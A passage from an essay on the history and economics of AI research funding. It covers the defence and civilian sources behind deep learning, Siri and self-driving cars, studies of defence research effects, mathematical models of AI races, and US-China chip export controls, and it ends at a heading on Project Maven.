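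The computing power came from chips made for video games. A graphics chip draws a moving scene by doing similar arithmetic for millions of points on the screen at the same time. A neural network needs the same kind of arithmetic, since each unit multiplies its inputs by the strengths of its connections and adds up the results. Nvidia, which three engineers founded in 1993 to make graphics chips for personal computers, released software in 2007 that let programmers use its chips for other calculations. People buying games paid to make the chips fast and cheap, although military money had helped too. ARPA had supported early computer graphics at the University of Utah, and DARPA had helped to fund the Stanford research that led to Nvidia's software.

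In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, began to build ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Her team used search engines to find pictures that people had posted online, then paid tens of thousands of workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk service to check what each one showed. The collection grew to more than 14 million images. The National Science Foundation, Google, Microsoft and other companies supported the team. ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, a dictionary of related words that the Navy had helped to finance at Princeton.

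In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a contest to classify ImageNet pictures into 1,000 categories. Their network had about 60 million adjustable connection strengths. They trained it on 1.2 million pictures for five or six days, using two Nvidia gaming graphics cards that sold for about $500 each. With five guesses allowed per picture, the network missed the right label 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the next best entrant. Within months Google had bought the company the three set up.

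| Ingredient | Main payers | Military contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, 1986 | A private foundation and the US Navy | Direct |
| LeCun's digit readers | AT&T | Little or none |
| Toronto and Montreal groups | Canadian public bodies and donors | Little or none |
| Graphics chips | Buyers of computer games | Early graphics research and some programming tools |
| Pictures on the web | Internet users and companies | The network that became the internet |
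| ImageNet | National Science Foundation and companies | Part of the cost of WordNet |

DARPA was also investing in a different way of giving computers knowledge. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Fikes and Garvey, 2020) describes a programme that began in 1997 and aimed to build collections of 100,000 to a million logical rules and statements. Each team of specialists wrote about 10,000 a year, so one team would have needed a century to reach a million. A second programme, in 2000, tried to let experts such as biologists enter what they knew without a specialist's help. Fikes, who had helped to write the planning program for the robot Shakey, is sympathetic to this work, which led to a standard language for describing data on the web. DARPA also funded speech and translation systems that learned from large amounts of data and, from 2004, some of LeCun's research on robots that used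 neural networks to see obstacles.

### Siri and the Grand Challenge

Siri, the best-known telephone assistant, began as a DARPA project. In 2003 the agency hired SRI International, formerly the Stanford Research Institute, to lead development of a software office assistant for military commanders that would learn from its users. The project, called CALO after a Latin word for a soldier's servant, cost about $150 million over five years and involved some 300 researchers. In 2007 SRI set up a company, Siri, to make a civilian version. Investors put in about $24 million, and the founders also drew on work that SRI had done for telephone companies. Apple bought the company in 2010 and built the assistant into the iPhone the next year. Siri's first speech recogniser came from Nuance, which had acquired Dragon's technology.

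DARPA contributed to self-driving cars through prizes. In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles should operate without crews by 2015. In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest over a desert course of about 142 miles. Fifteen vehicles set off, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, went a little over seven miles before getting stuck on an embankment. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a similar course, and a Stanford team led by Sebastian Thrun won $2 million with a time of just under seven hours.

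Stanford's car, Stanley, measured the ground ahead with lasers, but their range of about 22 metres was too short for driving fast. Its camera had a longer range but could not distinguish road from rock. The software therefore used ground that the lasers had measured as flat to learn what flat ground looked like in the camera images, then searched for similar ground farther ahead. It relearned constantly as the light and the surface changed. Such changes had caused problems for Strategic Computing's land vehicle.

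A third contest, in 2007, added traffic and junctions. Thrun and several of his Stanford colleagues joined Google that year to work on Street View, its collection of street-level photographs. In 2009 Google put Thrun in charge of a new self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. Chris Urmson from the Carnegie Mellon team also joined the project. The Army did not come close to its goal for 2015, so the contests did more for a civilian industry than for their sponsor.

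### Dividing the credit

Asking how much later deep learning would have come without each funder is a more useful way to assign credit than dividing it by percentages. If a result needs four ingredients, removing any one of them prevents the result, so each funder could claim all of the credit.

Without the Navy's grant, backpropagation would probably have been delayed only briefly, since several people had worked out versions of it independently. A group in Switzerland was already winning smaller image contests in 2011 with neural networks on graphics cards, so the Toronto team may have brought the breakthrough forward by only a year or two. Without computer games, researchers would have waited much longer for a machine that powerful that a student's supervisor could afford. The internet is the hardest case to judge, because other countries were building computer networks in the 1970s but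 none was clearly on the way to an open worldwide one.

The armed forces therefore deserve much of the credit for the foundations, including the early computers and the network, but only a little for what happened between 1990 and 2012. By the test used here, deep learning in 2012 was civilian-led. By contrast, DARPA paid for much more of the research behind Siri than investors did, though private investment funded its development into a product that people wanted. European governments and carmakers had financed a large self-driving car programme from 1987, before DARPA offered its prizes, and in 1995 one of its researchers' cars drove itself most of the way from Munich to Denmark. DARPA's main contribution was to bring together the people Google later hired, which probably sped up the industry by some years.

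### What wartime research did for American industry

People remember Siri and Stanley because they succeeded, so such cases are weak evidence of what defence research usually achieves. Economists have instead looked for its effects across whole industries. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency through which Vannevar Bush directed American wartime research. The agency signed 2,254 contracts, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 prices, with 461 companies, universities and other bodies. At the height of the war, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

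They divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT had its wartime radar laboratory. For each cluster they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from the agency's contracts. They then compared how patenting changed from before the war to after it in clusters with different shares.

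Gross and Sampat found that by 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than those without contracts. In an invented example, a heavily funded cluster goes from 100 patents a year before the war to 290 in 1970, while a cluster without contracts goes from 100 to 200. The second cluster shows what general growth would have produced, so the estimated effect is the difference between 290 and 200, or 45 per cent.

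This comparison works only if both kinds of cluster would have grown at the same rate without the war. They grew at the same rate during the 1930s, which supports this assumption. The agency also chose projects to help win the war quickly, with little regard for civilian demand afterwards. It may still have picked fields that were about to grow rapidly. Military equipment orders may also have gone to the same places, but Gross and Sampat tested for this and found little sign of it.

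New firms started up in the clusters and others moved in, apparently to be near skilled people and laboratories. Neither the wartime contractors nor patents that built directly on wartime inventions accounted for most of the growth. It was similar in clusters with more and less government-funded invention after the war. The whole effect came from counties already among the most inventive 5 per cent before the war. Some of it may have been research moving from elsewhere, since patenting fell in lightly funded clusters. A comparison with Britain and France suggests a real national gain, because American patenting in the most heavily funded technologies grew over 50 per cent more than theirs. But France had been occupied for four years, so it is an imperfect guide to what the United States would have done in peacetime.

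### Does defence research replace private research?

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 per cent, companies in that industry increased their own research spending by 5 to 6 per cent. Economists call this crowding in. Public money could instead have replaced private money, for example if the government had hired engineers whom companies would otherwise have employed. Their 2019 working paper, an earlier version of the study, sets out the method, using data on 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009.

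Governments do not hand out research money at random, so its effect on private spending is hard to measure. If they support industries that are already doing well, public and private spending will rise together even if neither affects the other. If they rescue failing industries, public money will look harmful.

The economists therefore used an "instrument", a quantity that shifts public research money for reasons unconnected with an industry's prospects. Their instrument was predicted defence research spending, which they calculated by multiplying each country's total defence research budget by the share an industry would normally receive. Suppose the budget rises by $100 million after a terrorist attack. If aerospace normally gets 40 per cent and textiles 1 per cent, the prediction is an extra $40 million for aerospace and $1 million for textiles, regardless of what the government actually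 spends on each. Wars, elections and attacks drive most changes in the total, and none of these has much to do with the prospects of aerospace firms that year. If private research then rises more in aerospace than in textiles, public money is the likely cause. Most countries do not publish the shares, so the economists estimated them from American and French data.

An attack could also lead aircraft makers to do more research because they expect more orders. To test this, the economists checked whether non-research military spending on equipment and wages predicted companies' research spending. It did not, though they could not completely rule out an effect of expected orders.

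The working paper's preferred estimate is that 10 per cent more public money for research brings 5.2 per cent more private money. Its standard error implies a range from about 1 to 9 per cent, so the estimate is less precise than "5 to 6 per cent" suggests. In French data on individual firms, the same increase in public money brought only 1.2 per cent more private money, though that still came to about 85 cents of private research for each extra public euro.

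The effect of defence research on productivity, the output that an economy gets from the same labour and equipment, was small. After the attacks of September 2001, American spending on defence research rose from 0.45 to 0.60 per cent of national income in three years. Moretti and colleagues calculate that this raised annual productivity growth, which then averaged about 0.4 per cent, by 0.005 percentage points. The true effect may be larger, because they measured only a few years and only gains within the same industry. But they also left out the cost of the taxes that funded the research.

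Neither study shows that defence money does more for industry than civilian money would. Moretti and colleagues state that they did not compare defence research with other public research, and Gross and Sampat had no civilian programme of similar size for comparison. The results also do not transfer directly to AI. Gross and Sampat studied patents up to 1970, but AI researchers often publish ideas that they never patent. Moretti and colleagues studied research spending in broad industries and did not single out AI. Gross and Sampat also doubt how far their findings apply to today's larger and more international research system.

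### Letting firms choose the topic

The way the military buys research may matter as much as the amount it spends. The Air Force gives small firms research contracts through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. Traditionally it invited proposals on very specific topics, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran "open" competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

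Howell and colleagues compared firms that narrowly won a contract with firms that narrowly lost. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the ranking decided who won. Firms just above and below the cutoff should be similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the contract. The main sample was 2,283 firms that had never won such an award before.

| Outcome | Effect of winning an open contract | Relative to the sample average |
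|---|---|---|
| Later military contract outside the programme | +11.4 percentage points | +69% |
| Later venture capital investment | +12 points | +178% |
| Later patent | +8.9 points | +79% |

Winning a conventional contract had no positive effect on any of these. But it made a firm more likely to win another contract from the same programme, which suggests that some firms had come to rely on the awards for income.

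The open competitions attracted younger firms and more from places like Silicon Valley, but this may not fully explain the difference, because Howell and colleagues also found benefits among firms that had applied for conventional contracts before. They also found that conventional topics led to more patents when the wording was less specific. They think that open contracts let firms offer technology the Air Force did not know about, and that a successful first contract shows investors there is a large customer waiting. The Air Force designed the competitions to promote spin-on, encouraging firms to adapt products they were already developing for civilian markets. The findings also fit the earlier history of AI, in which IPTO's loosely defined grants had more lasting results than a vehicle built to a schedule of demonstrations. However, the Air Force evidence comes from small firms over a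 few years, and it does not show whether a civilian agency running the same competition would have done as well.

### What grant calls ask of academics

The Pentagon kept funding university AI research after companies overtook it in computing. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined 7,187 documents in which Defense Department agencies invited research proposals between 2007 and 2023. They used software to search the documents, group them by theme and find calls repeated every year, and then read a selection closely. Suchman was among the critics of Strategic Computing in 1984.

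They argue that calling military-funded work "basic research" enlists academics in preparing for war while letting them feel they are doing something else. A 2024 call for faculty fellowships invited "blue sky" research with no specific application, but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. It suggested that studies of the brain could help connect soldiers with AI systems. An Army call to historically Black colleges sought research on laser sensing that could support artillery targeting. Applicants learn to describe their problems as the military sees them, and students join what one call referred to as the defence workforce.

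Widder and colleagues also describe a pattern they call "one small problem". In a funding call, the funder praises what a method has achieved, then says it does not yet work in realistic conditions, often meaning military ones. This justifies both the money already spent and further spending. In a 2021 call, for example, the funder mentioned the dramatic success of computers at chess and Go, then questioned whether the same approach would work on practical problems.

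A defender of these grants could accept the quotations but dispute the conclusion. A call describes what an agency hopes for, and Widder and colleagues did not examine which proposals won or how the winners used the money. They describe their reading as indicative, not as a full survey. Since the Mansfield Amendment, the law has in some form required officials to see some military interest in research before funding it, so they have reason to mention war even in a call for mathematics that they would have funded anyway.

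The calls also followed academic fashion more than they led it. Control theory was prominent in the late 2000s, the study of networks from about 2012 and AI most of all after 2021. Techniques tended to appear in the calls shortly after they became popular among researchers. In 2018, six years after the ImageNet contest, one call still referred to the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the field's most important method, and several calls excluded proposals that used it.

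Widder and colleagues do not quite make the charge this reply answers, that the Pentagon dictates what academics study. They call the enlistment mutual, because researchers also shape the military's expectations. They argue on moral grounds that the word "basic" does not separate a researcher from the uses a sponsor has announced, and this holds whoever chose the topic. The point matters most at universities such as Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the Defense Department, though its rules normally leave researchers free to publish. As with ARPA's early grants, the proposals that agencies accepted and rejected would be better evidence of whether the money changes the research.

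## 2013 to 2024: models of racing and the US-China contest

### A mathematical model of a race

In 2013, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a mathematical model of a race to build AI. The paper assumed that the first true AI would be so powerful that every team would want to finish first, even if that meant skimping on safety.

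Each team in the model has a capability, a number between zero and some upper limit, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI does not work, it causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

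A team values its own AI's success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e is "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival's success. The team does not care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one leads by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by setting its own safety below s − d. Overtaking is then worth slightly less than s − d to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays only if

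s − d > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety at d/e, or at 1 if d/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. They skip the intermediate step, saying only that winning would not compensate the second team for the extra risk. For a lead of 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Value to follower of letting the leader win | Limit of what follower could get by overtaking |
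|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns match because the leader gives up just enough safety to make overtaking pointless. The same lead can therefore result in complete safety or an 80 per cent chance of disaster, depending on how much the teams mind losing to each other.

The leader cannot add precautions without risking its lead, because the follower is taking risks too. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same formula as a limiting case of a more general model, and gives the follower's safety as (1 − e) times the leader's, where e is enmity. At enmity 0.5, the follower chooses 0.2 and the leader 0.4, which makes their scores equal. If the leader were any more cautious, it would lose the race. People seem to behave somewhat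 like the follower. In a simplified game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind led players to choose less safe development.

### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, or not even that. Not knowing one's own capability sounds odd, but they thought it close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

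| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities between 0 and 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities between 0 and 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety a little improves that chance slightly but adds risk to every race the team would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose, since it would rarely win by being careful. But when teams know only their own capabilities, a weak team wins only if both teams are weak. When they also know each other's, the leader cuts safety whenever the follower is close behind, even if both are strong and would have been careful without knowing how close the other was.

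In the second row, full information is safer than private information because the teams mind losing less, so a team that can see it is well behind will let the leader win. Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. With enmity 1, capabilities between 0 and 2 and full information, going from two teams to five raises it from 42 to 67 per cent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues qualify the finding by adding luck. In the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins, but in theirs a higher score only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 73 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 5, and 98 per cent at 20. When luck matters a lot, a team gains little by cutting precautions, so even close rivals stay fairly careful. In their simulation with enmity 0.9, full information was more dangerous than private information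 only above a decisiveness of about 6, where a team with a 0.2 lead wins about 77 per cent of the time.

Decisiveness also depends on what people believe. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress could make a race more dangerous by leading rivals to believe that every cut in safety brings them closer to winning. They also suggest that if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed how few missiles it had, it might have prevented the American build-up that followed the supposed missile gap. The example fits their model only loosely, because the United States responded by spending more, while the model fixes each side's resources in advance.

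A bigger lead is not always safer either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and others, states decide when to deploy a technology while they are still learning to make it safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger gap in this model lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

### What the 2013 model leaves out

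The 2013 model has one prize and a finish line, but AI companies earn money throughout the race and can speed up or pause in response to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms in a contest that never ends. Each firm chooses how fast to advance at every moment, while the level of capability society can safely handle rises at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

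Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year and keeping pace with safety would raise them by 6 per cent. In the simplest version of the model, with a constant risk, both firms do better by keeping pace with safety once racing carries more than a 4 per cent annual chance of disaster. Passing that threshold does not guarantee restraint, because each firm would still like to get ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can be stable, as in the stag hunt described earlier, and at high risk racing is no longer stable.

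*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. In its model, the loss from a catastrophe is the same in every player's payoff and cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying, so even an enormous disaster deters nobody. But the loss cancels only if waiting does not make the catastrophe less likely. That may be true for a minor player whose rivals will deploy regardless, but it is much less plausible for a leader whose rivals are mainly trying to keep up.

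Unlike the 2013 model, Fudenberg and Koh's also implies that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide new capabilities for a time can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin*, another 2026 model of firms facing a shared disaster, finds that imperfect monitoring can produce a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out in the hope that the other will stop first. In the 2013 model, knowing about a close rival only adds pressure, because teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other later. When firms meet repeatedly, they can use the same knowledge to make their own restraint depend on the other's.

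The 2013 model also leaves out the possibility that teams learn from a rival's work. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares three competing laboratories with three that follow a common rule on how much computing power to spend on research. The competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The laboratories that follow the rule take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 4 per cent. These figures are illustrative, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusts the strength of competition until the model reproduces that speed.

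If every laboratory in Gan's model published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, even with no rule requiring it. This is because no laboratory could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk that its own research added. In practice, laboratories publish more slowly and less completely, and publishing also helps foreign rivals. Free publication may help to explain why ARPA's laboratories raced so little in the 1960s, although they had no large prize to race for anyway.

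All these models also leave out losses to anyone outside the race. They count a disaster only as the loss of what the teams or firms hoped to gain. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that rivals can even harm themselves. Above a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, even though they expect to be worse off if they achieve it.

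### Commercial rivals fit the same equations

None of these results depends on who first paid for the technology. The 2013 model describes "teams", which could be states or companies. For companies, enmity is the share of the prize lost by coming second. Suppose the winner earns $100 million. If the loser keeps only $10 million, enmity is 0.9, and a leader with an advantage of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.22. If the loser can still earn $80 million by selling to other customers, enmity is 0.2, and the same leader can be completely safe. Several markets therefore make a race less dangerous, as long as the winner doesn't take them all.

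Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled states building military technology, using essentially the same structure as the 2013 model. Some evidence also suggests that commercial pressure alone can reduce safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites the senior safety researchers who left OpenAI and other laboratories in 2024, complaining that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety.

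Military use can still make a race worse, since a government that fears defeat in war will probably mind losing the race more than a company that fears lower sales does. But this effect depends on what rivals think the technology can do now, not on its military origins.

### China's 2017 plan

Governments began to talk about AI as a national contest soon after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The Obama administration published a national research strategy for AI that October. In July 2017 China's State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the following goals, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

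| By | China's position in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The plan was good evidence for the view that a race had begun. Its first paragraph referred to building a "first-mover advantage", and it described AI as a new focus of international competition that mattered to national security. It also described China as behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Two months later Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

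But most of the plan concerned the economy and public services. It proposed AI for factories, hospitals, schools, courts and the care of an ageing population, and for watching public opinion to keep society stable. It called for the market to lead and for companies to choose their own technical approaches. The state had not started China's AI industry either. The country's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018, *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*).

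### How far military-civil fusion reaches

One of the plan's main tasks was to bring civilian and military AI work together, as part of military-civil fusion, a wider policy that Xi Jinping had made a national strategy in 2015. The policy aims to let the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, use civilian technology, and to let civilian firms use military research. Chinese law gives the state wide powers to demand help, but that does not show how often the PLA uses a company's technology. American officials often describe the policy as if any Chinese AI company's work were available to the PLA.

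Contracts are better evidence. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The study, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found 1,560 winning organisations and focused on the 338 that won more than once. Nearly three-quarters of these were "nontraditional vendors" that reported no state ownership, but state-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing ties to the PLA still led the work.

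Private firms therefore have a real part in Chinese military AI, but they have not replaced the old defence industry. The PLA appears to want more from private firms. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, the PLA's requests for proposals describe sensitive needs in unusual detail, probably to attract commercial suppliers. However, published notices leave out secret contracts, and these totals count a small contract for ordinary software the same as a large one for a weapon.

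### The National Security Commission on AI

In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on how the United States should respond. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice-chairman was Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. Other members came from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's cloud business.

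The final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2021, said that the United States was unprepared for the coming competition and that China could overtake it as the leading AI power within a decade. The commission recommended doubling federal spending on non-military AI research every year, to reach $32 billion by 2026, and staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because it doubted that Russia and China would comply, but it wanted all three countries to affirm that only people would decide to use nuclear weapons.

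Some commissioners' companies stood to gain from more government spending on AI, as Edward Feigenbaum's had during the alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation project. That does not show the warning was insincere or wrong. China, unlike Japan, was also a military rival, and it had published a goal of leading the field.

### The chip export controls

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough. For advanced chips, he said, the United States now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible". On 7 October the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. It also barred Americans without a licence from helping to produce advanced chips there.

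Earlier restrictions had mostly targeted particular companies or military users, but these controls applied to the whole country. The department said that China was using advanced chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance, and officials argued that military-civil fusion made it impossible to sell to civilians without supplying the army. The CSET figures partly support this argument, since hundreds of private firms sell to the PLA. They also suggest that the controls affected many more civilian users than military ones.

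The 2022 rule covered chips that had high processing power and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, which exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the department changed the thresholds to cover these chips, and Nvidia produced a weaker one, the H20. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chip-making equipment, had by then introduced their own controls. In December 2024 the United States added limits on the fast memory that AI chips need.

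The controls then became part of trade bargaining. President Trump's administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, with the government taking 25 per cent. The Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case in January 2026. Supporters argued that selling chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But a government would be unlikely to sell computing power for a share of the revenue if it believed that computing power would decide a contest for survival.

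The controls slowed Chinese AI companies without stopping them. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, released R1, a widely admired system whose underlying model it had trained on about 2,000 H800 chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The effect on military AI is harder to judge, because many military uses need far less computing power than training a frontier model. CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* reports that Sam Bresnick, who co-wrote the contract study, took the variety of AI technologies the PLA was buying as a sign of how little the United States could do to constrain it.

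The 2013 model also shows how such controls could fail to make a race safer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they double the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.4 but also convince China that the United States wants to keep it down, which raises enmity from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety is 0.4 before and after. In the model, a policy that widens a lead makes the race safer only if enmity grows proportionally less than the lead.

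### The dispute over the label

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race was a risk in itself. Such talk can discourage people from debating safety or working with foreign colleagues, even if nobody is racing yet. It can also start a race by persuading governments that their rivals have already begun. In a real race, developers might also cut corners, and a clear winner might gain too much power. They suggested presenting AI as a technology from which all countries could benefit.

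Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argued against the "arms race" label on historical grounds in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2022. American experts had been convinced that they were racing Germany to the atomic bomb, and later that they were behind in missiles, and were wrong both times. These are good reasons to check what a rival is doing, but they are only two cases, and Americans were correct when they feared that the Soviet Union was working on a hydrogen bomb.

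Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, objects to the term "arms race" on different grounds. He told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that AI accounts for about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. Since that budget is about 3 per cent of GDP, spending on military AI is roughly 0.03 per cent of GDP, compared with 0.4 per cent for the Manhattan Project at its peak. Scharre instead describes an "adoption competition", in which success depends less on having the technology first than on working out how to use it, as it did with tanks and aircraft.

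The figure is strong evidence against an arms race in spending, but weaker evidence against other kinds. Companies pay for most advanced AI, so the defence budget excludes most of the spending on it. Scharre himself worries about an arms race in speed, in which armies hand more decisions to machines because they fear an enemy's machines will react faster. He also thinks AI could make war more likely by making military strength harder to measure. A government can count a rival's ships and aircraft, but it cannot easily tell whose software would control a swarm of drones better.

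Others think the contest is real. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) expect the race between the leading AI powers to intensify as AGI comes closer, but they disagree about the consequences. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that the speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. James Fearon doubts that the winner could dominate the world, because AGI would probably not let any country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. If he is right, losing would do far less harm than many advocates of racing assume. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre counted five separate "races" between the United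 States and China in a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*.

### Would racing pay?

Even if the contest is real, racing may be the wrong response. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the usual argument that each country should race whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. It argues that advocates overestimate the gains from racing, underestimate the dangers and forget that racing makes the other side more likely to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

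The prisoner's dilemma set out earlier shows why those estimates matter. Suppose the countries are choosing whether to race instead of whether to arm, and that the chance of a catastrophe, worth 0 to both, is 30 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do.

| What the two countries do | Value to A without the risk | Value to A with the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 4 | 2.8 |
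| Both race | 2 | 1.2 |
| A holds back, B races | 1 | 0.7 |

Including the risk turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, because A no longer gains by racing if B holds back. But holding back is the better choice for A only if it is more than about 71 per cent sure that B will do the same. If racing alone carried less than a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how dangerous the technology is, and people who think AGI is fairly safe can accept the whole argument and still want to race. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials might tolerate even a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

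### Do China's leaders see a race to general AI?

China's official policy in 2025 mostly supports the view of Rendall and colleagues that the country is not yet set on racing to superintelligence. At an April meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, Xi called for self-reliance in chips and basic software and said that AI development should concentrate on applications. In August the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan, which sets no date for achieving AGI but aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

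Some evidence, however, points to Chinese interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo said that China should attach importance to developing "general artificial intelligence", although the Chinese phrase can also mean AI with many uses. Some companies are more ambitious than the government. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke of going beyond it to superintelligence. The government could later adopt these goals, much as its 2017 plan followed investments that companies had already made.

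Public documents would not reveal a secret programme. The Allied physicists who read German journals during the war had the same problem. A large AI programme would be hard to hide completely because it needs huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, but foreigners would struggle to tell a data centre that trains a frontier model from one that serves ordinary customers.

China's behaviour over chips may be more revealing than its leaders' statements. When the United States allowed sales of the H20 again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, citing security risks. A government that wanted to reach AGI first above all else would probably have taken every chip it could get. Beijing seemed to care more about replacing American suppliers with its own, even if that slowed Chinese AI companies for some years. The two governments do fit the definition of a technology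 race in chips, since the United States tightened its export controls because it feared losing its lead, and China, worried about its supply, put more money into its own chip industry.

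## 2017 to 2026: AI companies and the armed forces

### Project Maven and Google's pledge

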